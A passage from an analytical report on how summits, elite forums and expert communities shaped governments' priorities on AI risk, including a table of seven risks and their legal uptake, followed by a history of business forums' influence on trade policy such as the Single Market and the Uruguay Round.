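Misuse and loss of control entered and left the agreements together because both belong to the idea of frontier AI as a special category. A host who dropped that category also dropped both risks. Military use hardly appears because governments discuss it in arms control talks and a separate series of summits.

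### How a summit produces its priorities

The declarations changed far more than the list of signatories. Of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley, 22 also signed in Paris, and all but Nigeria and Türkiye endorsed the New Delhi declaration. France and India both accepted the language on severe risk at Bletchley and Seoul, then hosted summits whose declarations left it out. The most obvious explanation is the host's choice of theme. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) lists the five topics France gave its summit: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Severe risk could have come up under "trust", but no topic required it.

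Donald Trump's return to the White House can't explain why France chose a new subject for the summit, because the ministers at Seoul were already calling the next meeting the "AI Action Summit" in May 2024, six months before the American election. His return did change what the United States would sign, and it may have made the old subject harder to restore.

Officials write most of a summit's statements before the summit opens. The European Commission told the EU's member states in November 2024 that it intended to endorse the Paris statements. It showed them drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025 and a final version on 4 February. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) shows that all of them had approved the text by the evening of 6 February. The summit opened on 10 February, so campaigners who proposed changes that morning were at least four days too late.

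The pattern was similar in India. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that the declaration came out late on a Saturday, a day after most people expected it. Yet the published text matches a draft dated 10 February in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), apart from small corrections and the list of countries, which the draft lacks.

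The guest list also narrows what people are likely to say. Britain kept its first summit small and included China in one meeting but not the other. France invited almost 100 countries and more than a thousand people from companies and civil society. According to the background text published by IEU Monitoring (2025), they were invited in recognition of "their commitment to the action promoted by the Summit". Organisers who choose guests partly for their commitment to the programme will probably hear fewer objections to it.

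Finally, a summit gives governments and companies a deadline for having something to announce. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced the AI Safety Institute the week before Bletchley, and the American government announced its own institute as the summit opened. Both institutes might have been created anyway, but a deadline helps officials settle whether to act this year or next. Hosts who want AI investment have little reason to put the technology's dangers at the top of the programme, and at Paris and New Delhi the big announcements were about money. President Macron promised 109 billion euros of investment in AI in France, and Fortune reported a "$200 billion boost" in its headline from New Delhi.

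### Loss of focus or overdue correction

The official names of the summits changed from "safety" to "action" to "impact", which was a loss for people worried about severe harm. Between the Seoul and New Delhi summits, AI became much more capable, while governments went from promising to set thresholds to leaving out the word "risk". Nobody announced that the work on thresholds had failed or explained who would finish it. Companies continued to set their own thresholds, so they decided when the models they profited from were too dangerous.

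The other side also has a serious case. Only three African countries signed at Bletchley, compared with 12 among the original endorsers at New Delhi. For many governments, the pressing problem is that their citizens can't use AI at all. Digital Watch's *AI and Digital @ WEF 2024 in Davos* (2024) reported that 2.6 billion people had no internet connection and that no African country ranked among the top 50 for AI research. A ministry in such a country could reasonably ask why it should devote its few days at a summit to the hypothetical behaviour of models built in California. The countries leading the discussion of dangers also had some self-interest, since their companies owned the technology.

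But this is an argument for adding subjects, not for removing any. The Seoul ministers' statement has sections on safety, innovation and inclusivity, and covers both biological weapons and poorer countries' access to AI in about four pages. Poorer countries would also suffer from an AI-assisted epidemic, and would probably have fewer hospitals to deal with it.

The new focus also won little for poorer countries. The signatories of the New Delhi declaration "take note" of six charters, platforms and playbooks, which in diplomatic language means they acknowledge them without promising anything. One is a charter for widening access to AI, which the declaration describes as voluntary and non-binding. Fortune reported that many people had hoped the summit would help middle powers avoid dependence on a few American and Chinese companies, and that some left with mixed feelings.

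A better defence of the Paris and New Delhi summits is that other groups were working on severe risk by then. Bengio's team published a full scientific report before Paris and a second before New Delhi, and the safety institutes went on testing models. Experts may well do that work better than heads of government. But they cannot decide how much risk a society should accept, which is what the thresholds were supposed to settle.

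### Guterres at Davos and the UN's panel

Governments also take their own ideas to private forums. Druzin and colleagues note that in January 2024 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told leaders at the WEF's Davos meeting that AI development without guardrails posed an "existential threat". In 2023 he had supported the idea of an international agency for AI and appointed an advisory body of 39 experts on how the world should govern it. He was using Davos to win support for a process he had already started.

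The audience was not especially receptive. Digital Watch used an AI tool to analyse 49 sessions at the meeting and counted almost three times as many positive arguments as negative ones. It found the discussions of AI governance "predictably filled with clichés". But Guterres could reach hundreds of chief executives there in half an hour, which he could hardly do in New York.

He wasn't the only official to use the meeting this way. China's premier, Li Qiang, said there that humans must control machines and that AI development needed a red line. Ursula von der Leyen cited the new Global Risks Report, which had just ranked disinformation first, and presented the EU's Digital Services Act as part of the response. The EU had adopted that law in 2022, so the ranking couldn't have caused it, but the ranking gave her a good opening for her speech.

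The UN process continued, though slowly. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), published by the China-based World Internet Conference, lists the steps. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted one resolution on trustworthy AI and another on helping countries build AI capacity. Later that year, governments agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue. A resolution in August 2025 set the terms for both, limiting them to non-military AI and giving neither any power to regulate. In February 2026, the United States was one of only two countries to vote against appointing the panel's 40 members.

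The first dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. At the opening, the panel warned in a preliminary report that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's capabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). The panel's 40 experts wrote the report in three months. Guterres named safety as one of four priorities, alongside human rights, capacity and transparency.

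More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 countries attended the dialogue, far more than at any WEF meeting. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) compared the governments' statements and found that they did not agree even on basic principles. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance to rest on human rights law. The Group of 77, which represents developing countries, did not mention human rights in its joint statement with China, and neither did Japan or Türkiye. Governments also said very little about where they could deal with AI that threatened peace or security. Access to AI was the one theme that recurred and looked likely to produce commitments. The most inclusive of these forums therefore had much the same priorities as New Delhi, which suggests that the change of subject did not just reflect the preferences of two hosts. The dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027.

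### The Manchester Compact

Severe risk returned to the top of one government's agenda at the end of 2026. On 30 November Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the government promised to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

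1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The first guardrail is about loss of control and the last is partly about misuse, the two risks that had disappeared after Seoul. If the second and third became obligations, they would commit governments to more than Bletchley did. Even then, the compact would fall short of what Miotti called adequate, because it doesn't limit development or require proof of safety in advance.

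Shortly before Burnham took office in the summer, the journalist Rowland Manthorpe found that AI was not a priority for him or his team. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by 22 September he was offering Britain as an "honest broker" for a global agreement. His office attributes his November warning to conversations with the AI Security Institute, as the AI Safety Institute is now called, and with the heads of AI companies. He had spoken to Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis two days before the warning. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the institute had also written to him that current safety methods have "significant limitations".

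Those conversations may explain how alarmed he sounded in November, but they came too late to explain the offer in September. Manthorpe, in *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, points to another possible motive. The Trump administration had cut off access to Fable, an Anthropic model, and people outside the United States who work on AI were urging their governments to respond. A prime minister might want an international agreement because he fears losing control of AI, losing access to it, or both.

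Either way, a public body that Britain presented at one summit was helping to set another summit's agenda three years later. The institute will also help draft international standards by publishing proposals before the G20 meets in Miami. Neither Davos nor Bilderberg has a documented role in this, though Burnham's phone calls gave company leaders the kind of access those meetings offer.

By early December the compact was still one government's proposal, so it had not reached step three. The G20 works by consensus. The AI principles it accepted in 2019 required very little, and compulsory incident reports or outside inspections would be much harder to accept. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), relaying a report by Politico, described American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. The "coalition of the willing" in the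 headline would resemble the second day at Bletchley, when a smaller group went ahead without China, but it might also have to go ahead without the United States, where most of the leading laboratories are.

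## Which ideas of AI risk gained a lasting place, and why

By the end of 2026, four of the seven AI risks had reached step five on the scale of uptake, meaning that a law somewhere required companies to address them. Loss of control was one of the four, although governments had left it out of their last two summit declarations. Job loss, to which the WEF gave the most space in 2026, had not reached step five.

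### Seven risks on the scale of uptake

| AI risk | Main sponsors | First known forum mention | Highest step | Evidence for the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | Trade unions, labour economists, the WEF | WEF, 2015 | 4 | The International Labour Organization's observatory on AI and work, opened in 2024 |
| Disinformation | Fact-checkers, election officials, the European Commission | WEF, 2013 (not yet about AI) | 5 | The EU's Digital Services Act, 2022 |
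| Bias and rights abuses | Civil rights groups, academic researchers | WEF, 2018 | 5 | The EU's ban on social scoring, in force since 2025 |
| Misuse | Security agencies, biosecurity researchers, AI companies | WEF, 2019 | 5 | Duties for the most capable models in the EU's AI Act, 2024 |
| Military use | Academics, Human Rights Watch, the Red Cross | WEF, 2015 | 4 | The UN Institute for Disarmament Research's work on military AI |
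| Concentration of power | Competition authorities, critics of large technology companies | WEF, 2021 | 4 | The British competition authority's review of AI models, 2023 |
| Loss of control | AI safety researchers, some heads of AI companies | WEF, 2015 | 5 | The same duties in the AI Act, and a California law of 2025 |

Earlier mentions probably exist, because most of what people say at these meetings never reaches print.

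Whether loss of control has gained a lasting place is the most debatable case. Druzin and colleagues, who surveyed the law in early 2025, found that the AI Act does not directly confront the risk of human extinction. They noted that it requires a way to switch off some systems, but doubted that this would work in practice. However, the Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Its preamble, in discussing these risks, repeats the Bletchley Declaration's wording on "unintended issues of control" and attributes the concern to "international approaches". EU negotiators agreed on the Act a month after the Bletchley summit. The shared wording is good evidence that a state forum influenced a law, because it would be hard to explain any other way.

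California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on catastrophic AI risk in September 2024, then signed a narrower one a year later. The new law requires the largest developers to publish how they assess such risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control. Both the European and the Californian law require companies to examine these risks, but companies don't need a regulator's permission to train a more powerful model.

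Some of the other placings depend on definitions. The Digital Services Act makes large platforms assess threats to elections whether or not AI produced the false content. Military use could arguably go higher if general laws and internal directives counted, since the law of war covers every weapon and a Pentagon directive has required senior officials to review autonomous weapons since 2012. Concentration of power is at step four only in the sense of market power, because competition authorities examine whether a company can shut out its rivals. They don't examine whether it could one day dominate a government, and that wider danger would be hard to place above step two.

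A risk can reach step five through a single law in one place, so the scale doesn't measure how widely governments deal with it. *Mapping the AI governance landscape* (Snorovikhina, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify more than 1,000 documents, most of them American. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which publishes the results, lists security flaws, governance failure, unreliable systems, privacy and lack of transparency as the most widely covered subjects, and centralised power among the five least covered. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026) scored 21 laws, codes and other instruments on 29 risks, from 0 if the instrument ignored the risk to 3 if it included enforcement. The average was 0.64, and economic and societal risks scored close to zero. Both studies are rough, but they support placing job loss and concentrated power lower.

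For each of the four risks at step five, officials can order a fairly cheap test or label, such as an audit for bias, a mark on synthetic video, or a trial of whether a model can help make a pathogen or copy itself. Nobody can test whether a model will cause unemployment, and serious remedies for job loss or concentrated power might involve taxing companies or breaking them up. This difference may explain which risks gained a lasting place, but that is only an inference from seven cases. Military use doesn't fit it well, because armies can test their weapons but governments are reluctant to restrict themselves.

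### The eight-year gap

If the forums drove these priorities, they should have raised each risk a plausible interval before governments acted on it. For three of the seven risks, governments acted first. Governments began talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva in May 2014, eight months before the WEF's 2015 report described the danger. The EU adopted limits on fully automated decisions about people in 2016, two years before the WEF published a paper on discriminatory algorithms. The European Commission proposed its Digital Markets Act, which restrains the largest technology companies, in December 2020, a month before the WEF's survey listed "digital power concentration".

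The WEF warned about disinformation and job loss before governments acted on them, but other explanations for the government action are more convincing. The WEF warned of "digital wildfires" of false information in 2013, and the EU set up a team to counter disinformation in 2015. EU leaders wanted the team because of Russian campaigns during the conflict in Ukraine, which they would have noticed without the WEF. On jobs, the WEF and governments both routinely cited a 2013 estimate by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation.

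The timing is also consistent with the WEF having influenced policy on misuse, since its 2019 report came about four years before the G7's code, but security agencies had their own reasons to worry about misuse.

The WEF printed Russell's warning about loss of control in January 2015 and his proposed solution in 2017, but no government set up a body to work on the problem until Britain did in 2023. Governments had already heard of the idea. In October 2016 the White House published a report on the future of AI that discussed superintelligence and concluded that such long-term concerns should have little impact on current policy.

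This could mean that an elite forum's attention was worth very little. It could also mean that an unfamiliar idea needs years of preparation before officials can do anything with it. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) offers a way to compare these explanations. It analyses AI researchers as an epistemic community, a network of experts whose recognised knowledge gives them a claim to advise on policy. According to the political scientist Mai'a Cross, whose work it draws on, such a network is more likely to have influence under these conditions:

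- The issue is uncertain and prominent.
- The experts have access to decision-makers and understand them.
- The subject is technical, with respected data, and the experts' aims fit those of existing institutions.
- They get involved early, or while the decision is still a technical one.
- They are credible, and more united than their competitors.

In 2015 the safety researchers already had some access and credibility, since Russell was writing for the WEF and Hassabis was going to Bilderberg. But the issue was not prominent, and there was hardly any data because nobody had built a system worth testing. By 2023 GPT-4 existed, and ARC Evals had a method for testing whether it could copy itself. Paul Christiano, who founded the organisation behind those tests, joined the advisory board of Britain's AI taskforce that year. In 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute.

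Slow preparation is therefore a good explanation of how safety researchers gained influence. It is a much weaker argument for the WEF's influence, because the WEF had given the idea a few pages but no money or staff. If the WEF had left Russell out of its 2015 report, the Future of Life Institute would almost certainly have awarded its research grants anyway, and OpenAI would still have built GPT-4.

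### What changed in 2023

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is the obvious explanation for when governments took up AI risk, but it doesn't explain which dangers they chose. It gave ministers and their voters direct experience of a capable system, and GPT-4 followed four months later. People could use the same products in London, Paris and New Delhi, yet governments there chose quite different themes for their summits. Severe risk also dropped out of the summit texts as models improved, so greater capability did not reliably bring more attention to it.

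The British case shows more precisely when the focus changed. When the government announced its AI taskforce in April 2023, the aim was largely to help Britain build and adopt safe AI. On 24 May, Rishi Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street, and the official statement on the meeting mentioned "existential threats". Six days later all three signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, along with Hinton, Bengio and many other scientists. By September the government had renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce and made severe risks its main subject.

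The 2023 statement beginning "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" spread further than anything the WEF had written about AI. Dowden repeated those words at the UN that September. Ursula von der Leyen had advised on the WEF's 2015 report, but she quoted the 2023 statement to the European Parliament that same month. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to critics of such warnings, remarks on how quickly concern about existential risk had reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament.

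The effects of the meetings are hard to separate from those of the statement, because the same company heads took part in both. Together they explain the choice of danger better than ChatGPT does. They also show that executives could reach a prime minister without Davos or Bilderberg. Publicity alone achieved less. No government imposed the pause that the Future of Life Institute's letter had asked for in March.

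National security matters more in explaining why misuse gained a lasting place. The US government restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out, so it was already treating the most powerful AI as a strategic technology. Security concerns also helped the government's work on misuse survive a change of administration. In 2025 the Trump administration removed "safety" from the name of the US AI Safety Institute but kept its work on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons.

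Newspapers are a less likely cause. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched Swedish newspapers for opinion articles from 2000 to October 2023. They found 318 that mentioned AI and kept the 74 that were mainly about it. Three readers sorted these by whether the central argument concerned a short-term risk, a long-term risk or no risk. Academics wrote 31 of the 74 articles and politicians wrote 14. Of the 11 articles on long-term risk, academics wrote eight and politicians wrote none. A single mathematician wrote four of the 11. Articles about short-term risks increased most after ChatGPT's release.

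Bruinsma and colleagues concluded that academics were leading the Swedish debate. Academics certainly wrote the most, and the study shows that a few persistent people can write much of what a country reads about extreme AI risk. But the sample is small, and it doesn't show that ministers followed the academics.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to extract 47,731 negative effects of AI from English-language news published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Societal risks ranked first of six categories, and existential risks ranked fifth, ahead of only environmental risks. If governments had simply followed the news, loss of control probably would not have reached step five before job loss.

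The idea entered law mainly because experts, company heads and officials took it up, not because of a mass movement. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argued that warnings of extinction had not produced sustained public mobilisation.

### A community of experts

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how those experts became a group. They examined four activities: online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes their method as ethnography, the close observation of a group's habits.

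By one account, several overlapping circles merged into one community. Some members came from effective altruism, which tries to work out how to do the most good, and others from longtermism, which gives great weight to people who will live in the far future. A student might join a reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, get career advice from the same circle and take a job at an AI company, then spend evenings on forums where colleagues discuss the latest safety papers. Members carried their shared assumptions into companies, universities and policy organisations.

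Philanthropy paid for much of this. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund gave money to many of the community's organisations, media projects and researchers. The fund dissolved after his cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt that November, but the community carried on. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said philanthropic money also funds fellows in major newsrooms. She said about a fifth of the people on *Time* magazine's recent lists of the most influential people in AI came from AI safety.

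The community therefore had the means to influence policy, but it is unclear how much difference it made. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, saw signs of the community's influence in a plan for AI policy by a group of American senators. The plan had a section on guarding against risks, but it made headlines for its focus on innovation. The community had donors and well-placed members even when Newsom vetoed California's first bill and when severe risk disappeared from the Paris statement. Money was clearly not sufficient, though it may have been necessary for the community's successes in 2023, since somebody had to pay for the research and the staff.

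Ahmed's account has also led to worries that members reinforce each other's beliefs until they all think alike. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) provides some evidence against this. It reports long interviews with 17 AI safety experts, many of whom regarded a takeover by misaligned AI as the main threat. But the interviewer met more opposition to the standard views than expected and found the field split on many important questions. Seventeen people is a small sample, and they could disagree about strategy while still sharing assumptions that an outsider would question. In 2023, the community probably did not meet Cross's condition about unity, because researchers who put present harms first were publicly attacking its priorities.

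### Who decides which causes a network adopts

Political scientist Charli Carpenter studied why campaigners take up some weapons and ignore others that seem just as bad. *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda* (Carpenter, 2011) compares landmines and blinding lasers, which international rules restrict, with depleted uranium and autonomous weapons, which campaigners were neglecting. She concluded that the best-connected organisations in a network, more than governments or the people who first raise an issue, decide which causes advance. Other organisations follow their lead, and a cause they decline usually gets nowhere, however dedicated its supporters are.

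Autonomous weapons soon provided an example. In a post on the blog Duck of Minerva previewing her later book, Carpenter recounts that academics had raised the issue since 2004 and the main disarmament groups had ignored it for over seven years. One campaigner told her in 2009, "You don't need a norm for science fiction." Then the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross discussed the ethical problems in a speech in late 2011, and Human Rights Watch called for a ban in 2012. Within a month, nine well-known organisations had joined the steering committee of a new campaign. The weapons had barely changed, and nobody had yet deployed fully autonomous ones.

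Carpenter argues that leading organisations judge a cause partly by who else works on it, which of their existing causes it resembles, and how adopting it would affect their relationships. A good cause can fail because it falls between two organisations' areas of work.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen (2019), in *Targeting Lethal Weapons*, objected that this gives the large organisations too much credit. They compared six disarmament campaigns using interviews, campaigners' careers and links between websites. The same small group of professionals repeatedly took leading roles as they moved between organisations, and they steered their employers towards issues that suited their expertise. The timing of new campaigns depended largely on when an earlier one had freed up people and money, and on competition to be first with a new issue.

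Carpenter was writing about advocacy groups and international organisations, so her account does not fit AI exactly. The WEF, a very well-connected organisation, published a warning about loss of control in 2015, and nobody followed. This is probably because connections matter only within the right network. The WEF is central among chief executives and finance ministers. The bodies that could act on alignment were science ministries, security agencies and AI laboratories, which had little reason to wait for the WEF's approval.

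In 2023, Britain came closer to filling the role of Human Rights Watch. It had money, scientists and a summit to offer, and other governments soon set up institutes like its own. The same account helps explain the reversal in Paris and New Delhi. As hosts, France and then India held the central position, and most governments accepted the new themes.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen's version describes the staff better than it describes the governments. Christiano, for example, took the same expertise from a non-profit to two governments. The version's emphasis on individuals also explains how some of the work can continue after a summit host loses interest, since the specialists still have jobs and know one another.

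### Did extreme risk crowd out present harms?

As extreme risk gained attention in 2023, many researchers complained that it was pushing aside the damage AI was already doing. A *Nature* editorial that June asked people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out the reasoning behind such complaints. By this reasoning, talk of extinction makes AI seem more powerful, which attracts investment, and puts technology executives at the centre of the policy debate, where they can argue for self-regulation. Both effects would draw attention away from people whom AI is harming now.

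*Examining Popular Arguments* mainly disputes the causes of technology executives' influence, arguing that they were rich and prominent before they signed anything about extinction and would probably dominate debates about AI in any case. This reply is reasonable but doesn't fully answer the complaint, because an executive who already has access to a minister can still use it to discuss a future catastrophe instead of, say, the copyright in his company's training data.

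Another argument for putting present harms first is that the evidence for them is better. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that none of the developments Bostrom's theory requires had materialised, whereas job losses, bias and concentrated computing power were already visible. The first claim is weaker now, because AI does a growing share of the research that produces better AI, but the second doesn't depend on it. People who lose a job or a welfare payment because of AI have a claim on governments' attention whatever happens with superintelligence.

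*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested how news about AI affects public opinion. In three online experiments in 2024, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain either read five news items about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate risks or benefits, or, in a control group, read none. They then rated several dangers.

Reading about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one, but it did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. Throughout, they thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophe. In one of the three experiments, those who read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not appear again in the next,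 larger experiment.

This is good evidence that frightening headlines don't make the public forget about bias or job losses. It reveals little about officials, who have limited staff and meeting time and were largely the subject of the complaint. The evidence on officials is mixed. President Biden's October 2023 order covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as the largest training runs. The EU law that imposes duties on systemic risk also bans social scoring. Private funding for work on present harms continued too. On the day the Bletchley summit opened, ten American foundations announced that they would spend more than 200 million dollars on such work. Ahmed maintains that research on advanced AI still receives far more money than work on everyday harms.

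Summit programmes provide the best evidence that severe risks crowded out present harms. At Bletchley, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with severe dangers, leaving one for democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said other international processes were better suited to those subjects. If the focus on severe risk had kept present harms off the agenda, they should have returned when that focus ended. In Paris many of them did, including job loss and market concentration. But in New Delhi the governments named neither bias nor disinformation, so it seems that a host who wants to promote AI can leave out both severe risks and present harms.

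Critics of the extinction debate often rank job loss and concentrated power among their top concerns, but these risks also had no dedicated AI law before 2023. The focus on extreme risk therefore can't have displaced such laws, though it may have drawn away some of the attention that could have produced them.

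## The record on trade and globalization

Private forums should have their greatest influence on governments in trade, because most of their members run companies that sell and invest across borders. These members have far more to gain from open markets than from any policy on AI. The best-documented success is the European Community's Single Market of 1992, though the forum behind it was not the WEF.

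### The Round Table and the Single Market

By the early 1980s the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU, had abolished tariffs between its members. But lorries still queued at borders for paperwork, and governments bought mostly from national firms. Each country also had its own technical standards, so a company like Philips had to make several versions of the same television.

Pehr Gyllenhammar, the head of the Swedish carmaker Volvo, asked the European Commission about setting up a forum for industry. *The rise and fall of private advocacy forums* (Ballor and Pitteloud, 2025) describes how the commissioners Étienne Davignon and François-Xavier Ortoli worked with him to create the European Round Table of Industrialists in 1983, with sixteen company heads. Public officials thus helped set up a group that would lobby the Commission, which regarded its members as "policy consultants"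 and met them regularly.

In January 1985 Wisse Dekker, the head of Philips and a member of the Round Table, presented a plan called "Europe 1990" in Brussels. It set out a timetable for removing barriers in border formalities, technical standards, government purchasing and taxes such as VAT. Within days Jacques Delors, the new president of the Commission, proposed to the European Parliament that the Community remove its internal borders by 1992. In June the Commission published a list of about 300 measures. The following year the governments signed the Single European Act, which let them pass most of these measures by majority vote. The Round Table then formed a committee to keep up the pressure, and its members lobbied the leaders of their own countries.

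The political scientist Maria Green Cowles, who studied the episode in the 1990s, concluded that the executives had helped set the Community's agenda. In 1993, Delors named the Round Table as one of the main forces behind the Single Market. The evidence for the Round Table's influence includes a dated text, a known recipient, and testimony from the official who acted. The WEF's claims usually lack this kind of evidence.

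Delors may not have got the idea for the single market from Dekker. The Commission already had a programme for the internal market in 1984, and Margaret Thatcher's government had asked for a genuine common market in goods and services that summer. The political scientist Andrew Moravcsik argued in 1991 that the decisive step was a bargain between Britain, France and West Germany, which became possible after France gave up its socialist economic experiment in 1983. The Round Table probably contributed by adding a deadline, assuring governments that big industry wanted the change, and then complaining when they were slow.

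Its members disagreed about what the market was for. Ballor and Pitteloud found that Davignon and Ortoli wanted to build up European companies, while some of the executives wanted to open markets much more widely. They could all support a programme that made European industry more competitive and stopped governments from protecting national firms. Small businesses and trade unions did not have access to the Commission comparable to Volvo's, even though Sweden was not a member of the Community.

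### The Uruguay Round and a meeting in Lausanne

The World Economic Forum (WEF) claims a role in starting the Uruguay Round, the negotiation that extended world trade rules to services and intellectual property and created the World Trade Organization in 1995. Until then, the rules came from a treaty, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). In a book for its fiftieth annual meeting, the WEF says it invited the trade ministers of the top 12 trading nations and the head of GATT to Lausanne, where they "launched the idea of a new trade round".

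The WEF has given more than one account of this meeting. The book puts it in the chapter on 1983. An older official history, copied on an activist site as The Yes Men's *Our History*, mentions ministers from 17 countries and lists the meeting next to an event of 1982. The historian Hiepel gives a third version in *The European Management Forum*, where the idea "is said to" come from informal gatherings at Davos. She also warns that historians of the WEF have only its official history to rely on.

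Whether the Lausanne meeting could have launched the idea of the Uruguay Round depends on whether it took place in 1982 or 1983. GATT ministers who met in Geneva in November 1982 already intended to launch a major new negotiation, but the talks stalled on agriculture, according to the WTO's *Uruguay Round*. When the conference opened, NZPA's *G.A.T.T. talks centre on Brussels-U.S. feud* reported that the European Community had come under fire for refusing to consider further liberalisation. A Lausanne meeting earlier in 1982 might have helped ministers prepare for Geneva, but a meeting in 1983 would have been too late to launch the idea. The WTO traces the round to the work programme that ministers agreed in Geneva, and does not mention the WEF.

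Governments also pushed for the round without any visible help from the WEF. Japan's prime minister, Yasuhiro Nakasone, proposed it in November 1983, and the United States supported him. In May 1984 the American trade representative, William Brock, called ministers to Washington, where developing countries insisted that rich countries first keep their earlier promises, as the journalist Raghavan (1984) reported from Geneva in *Washington Meeting Agrees on Priority to GATT Work Programme*. In March 1985 seven experts appointed by the head of GATT supported a new round, according to Raghavan (1985) in *Support to New Round from "Eminent Persons"*. Ministers launched it in September 1986 in Punta del Este, Uruguay, although the WEF's book gives the location as Montevideo.

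Still, the WEF could have played some part. SUNS (1985), a news service that follows trade talks, reported that the United States was promoting the round at informal meetings and in bodies outside GATT. The guests at the WEF's closed gathering of economic leaders in 1984 included GATT's director-general, a deputy American trade representative, and the Swiss central banker who chaired the seven experts, so relevant officials had a chance to talk. Showing that the WEF made a difference would require minutes of the Lausanne meeting, or a minister's statement that the meeting had changed his government's position. A later Lausanne meeting of trade ministers, which SUNS's *Some GATT Ministers Review Uruguay Round Progress* (1987) records, was a separate event that the Swiss government organised after the round had begun.

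The claim has spread partly because both sides find it useful. The American campaign group Public Citizen repeats it as a sign of what the WEF can do in private. The WEF seems less sure of the claim's importance, since it left the round out of *Davos and beyond* (2019), a list of its proudest moments that it later updated for 2025.

Business influence on the content of the Uruguay Round is much easier to document. In 1988, a committee of about a dozen American companies, including Pfizer and IBM, published a detailed proposal for intellectual property rules that it had written with European and Japanese business federations. The political scientist Susan Sell found that the final agreement contained most of what they wanted. The companies lobbied openly and didn't need Davos to do so.

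Davos has a stronger claim to have influenced the North American Free Trade Agreement. Carlos Salinas, the president of Mexico, went there in early 1990 looking for European investment, but found Europeans more interested in the countries then emerging from communism. During the meeting, his government approached the American trade representative, Carla Hills, about a free trade agreement. Ronald Reagan had proposed something similar a decade earlier, but disappointment at Davos helped persuade Salinas, who had the power to open negotiations, to pursue an agreement.

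### Trade ministers beside Davos

WTO members began another round of trade negotiations in Doha in 2001. As the talks stalled, the Swiss government invited trade ministers to informal meetings alongside the WEF's own. The environmental group Friends of the Earth objected that the ministers' meetings were private and included the WEF's corporate members. Joseph Deiss, the Swiss economics minister, replied that the ministers would make no decisions there (Swissinfo, *Deiss defends trade talks in Davos*).

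Ministers from 24 countries attended Davos in January 2005, and Capdevila (2005) predicted in *Starring Role for the Doha Round* that people would remember that year's meeting for reviving the Doha trade talks. The talks collapsed in July 2006. About 30 participants tried again at Davos the following January and expressed renewed commitment, but Swissinfo reported that observers were disappointed. Negotiations broke down again in Geneva in 2008, and in 2015 WTO members could not agree to reaffirm the round.

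Discussion then turned to saving the WTO. SECO's *Trade Ministers in Davos discuss way ahead in WTO* (2018) and EAER's *Trade ministers in Davos address challenges faced by WTO* (2019), both from the Swiss government, describe meetings of 29 and 32 WTO members, respectively. The 2019 agenda included ideas for reform. That December, the WTO's appeals body stopped working because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges.

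Trade ministers already knew one another and met often, but they disagreed about farm subsidies and about how far poorer countries should open their markets. Another private conversation could do little to settle these disputes because the ministers' parliaments and farmers would not let them give way.

Smaller groups of governments did better, and they used Davos to announce what they already agreed on. In January 2019, 76 WTO members announced negotiations on electronic commerce there. Most of the participants had settled on a text by July 2024, though the United States had not accepted it. At Davos in January 2020, the EU, China and 15 other members agreed to build a substitute for the WTO's appeals body, and the substitute began work within months.

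### The Global Compact

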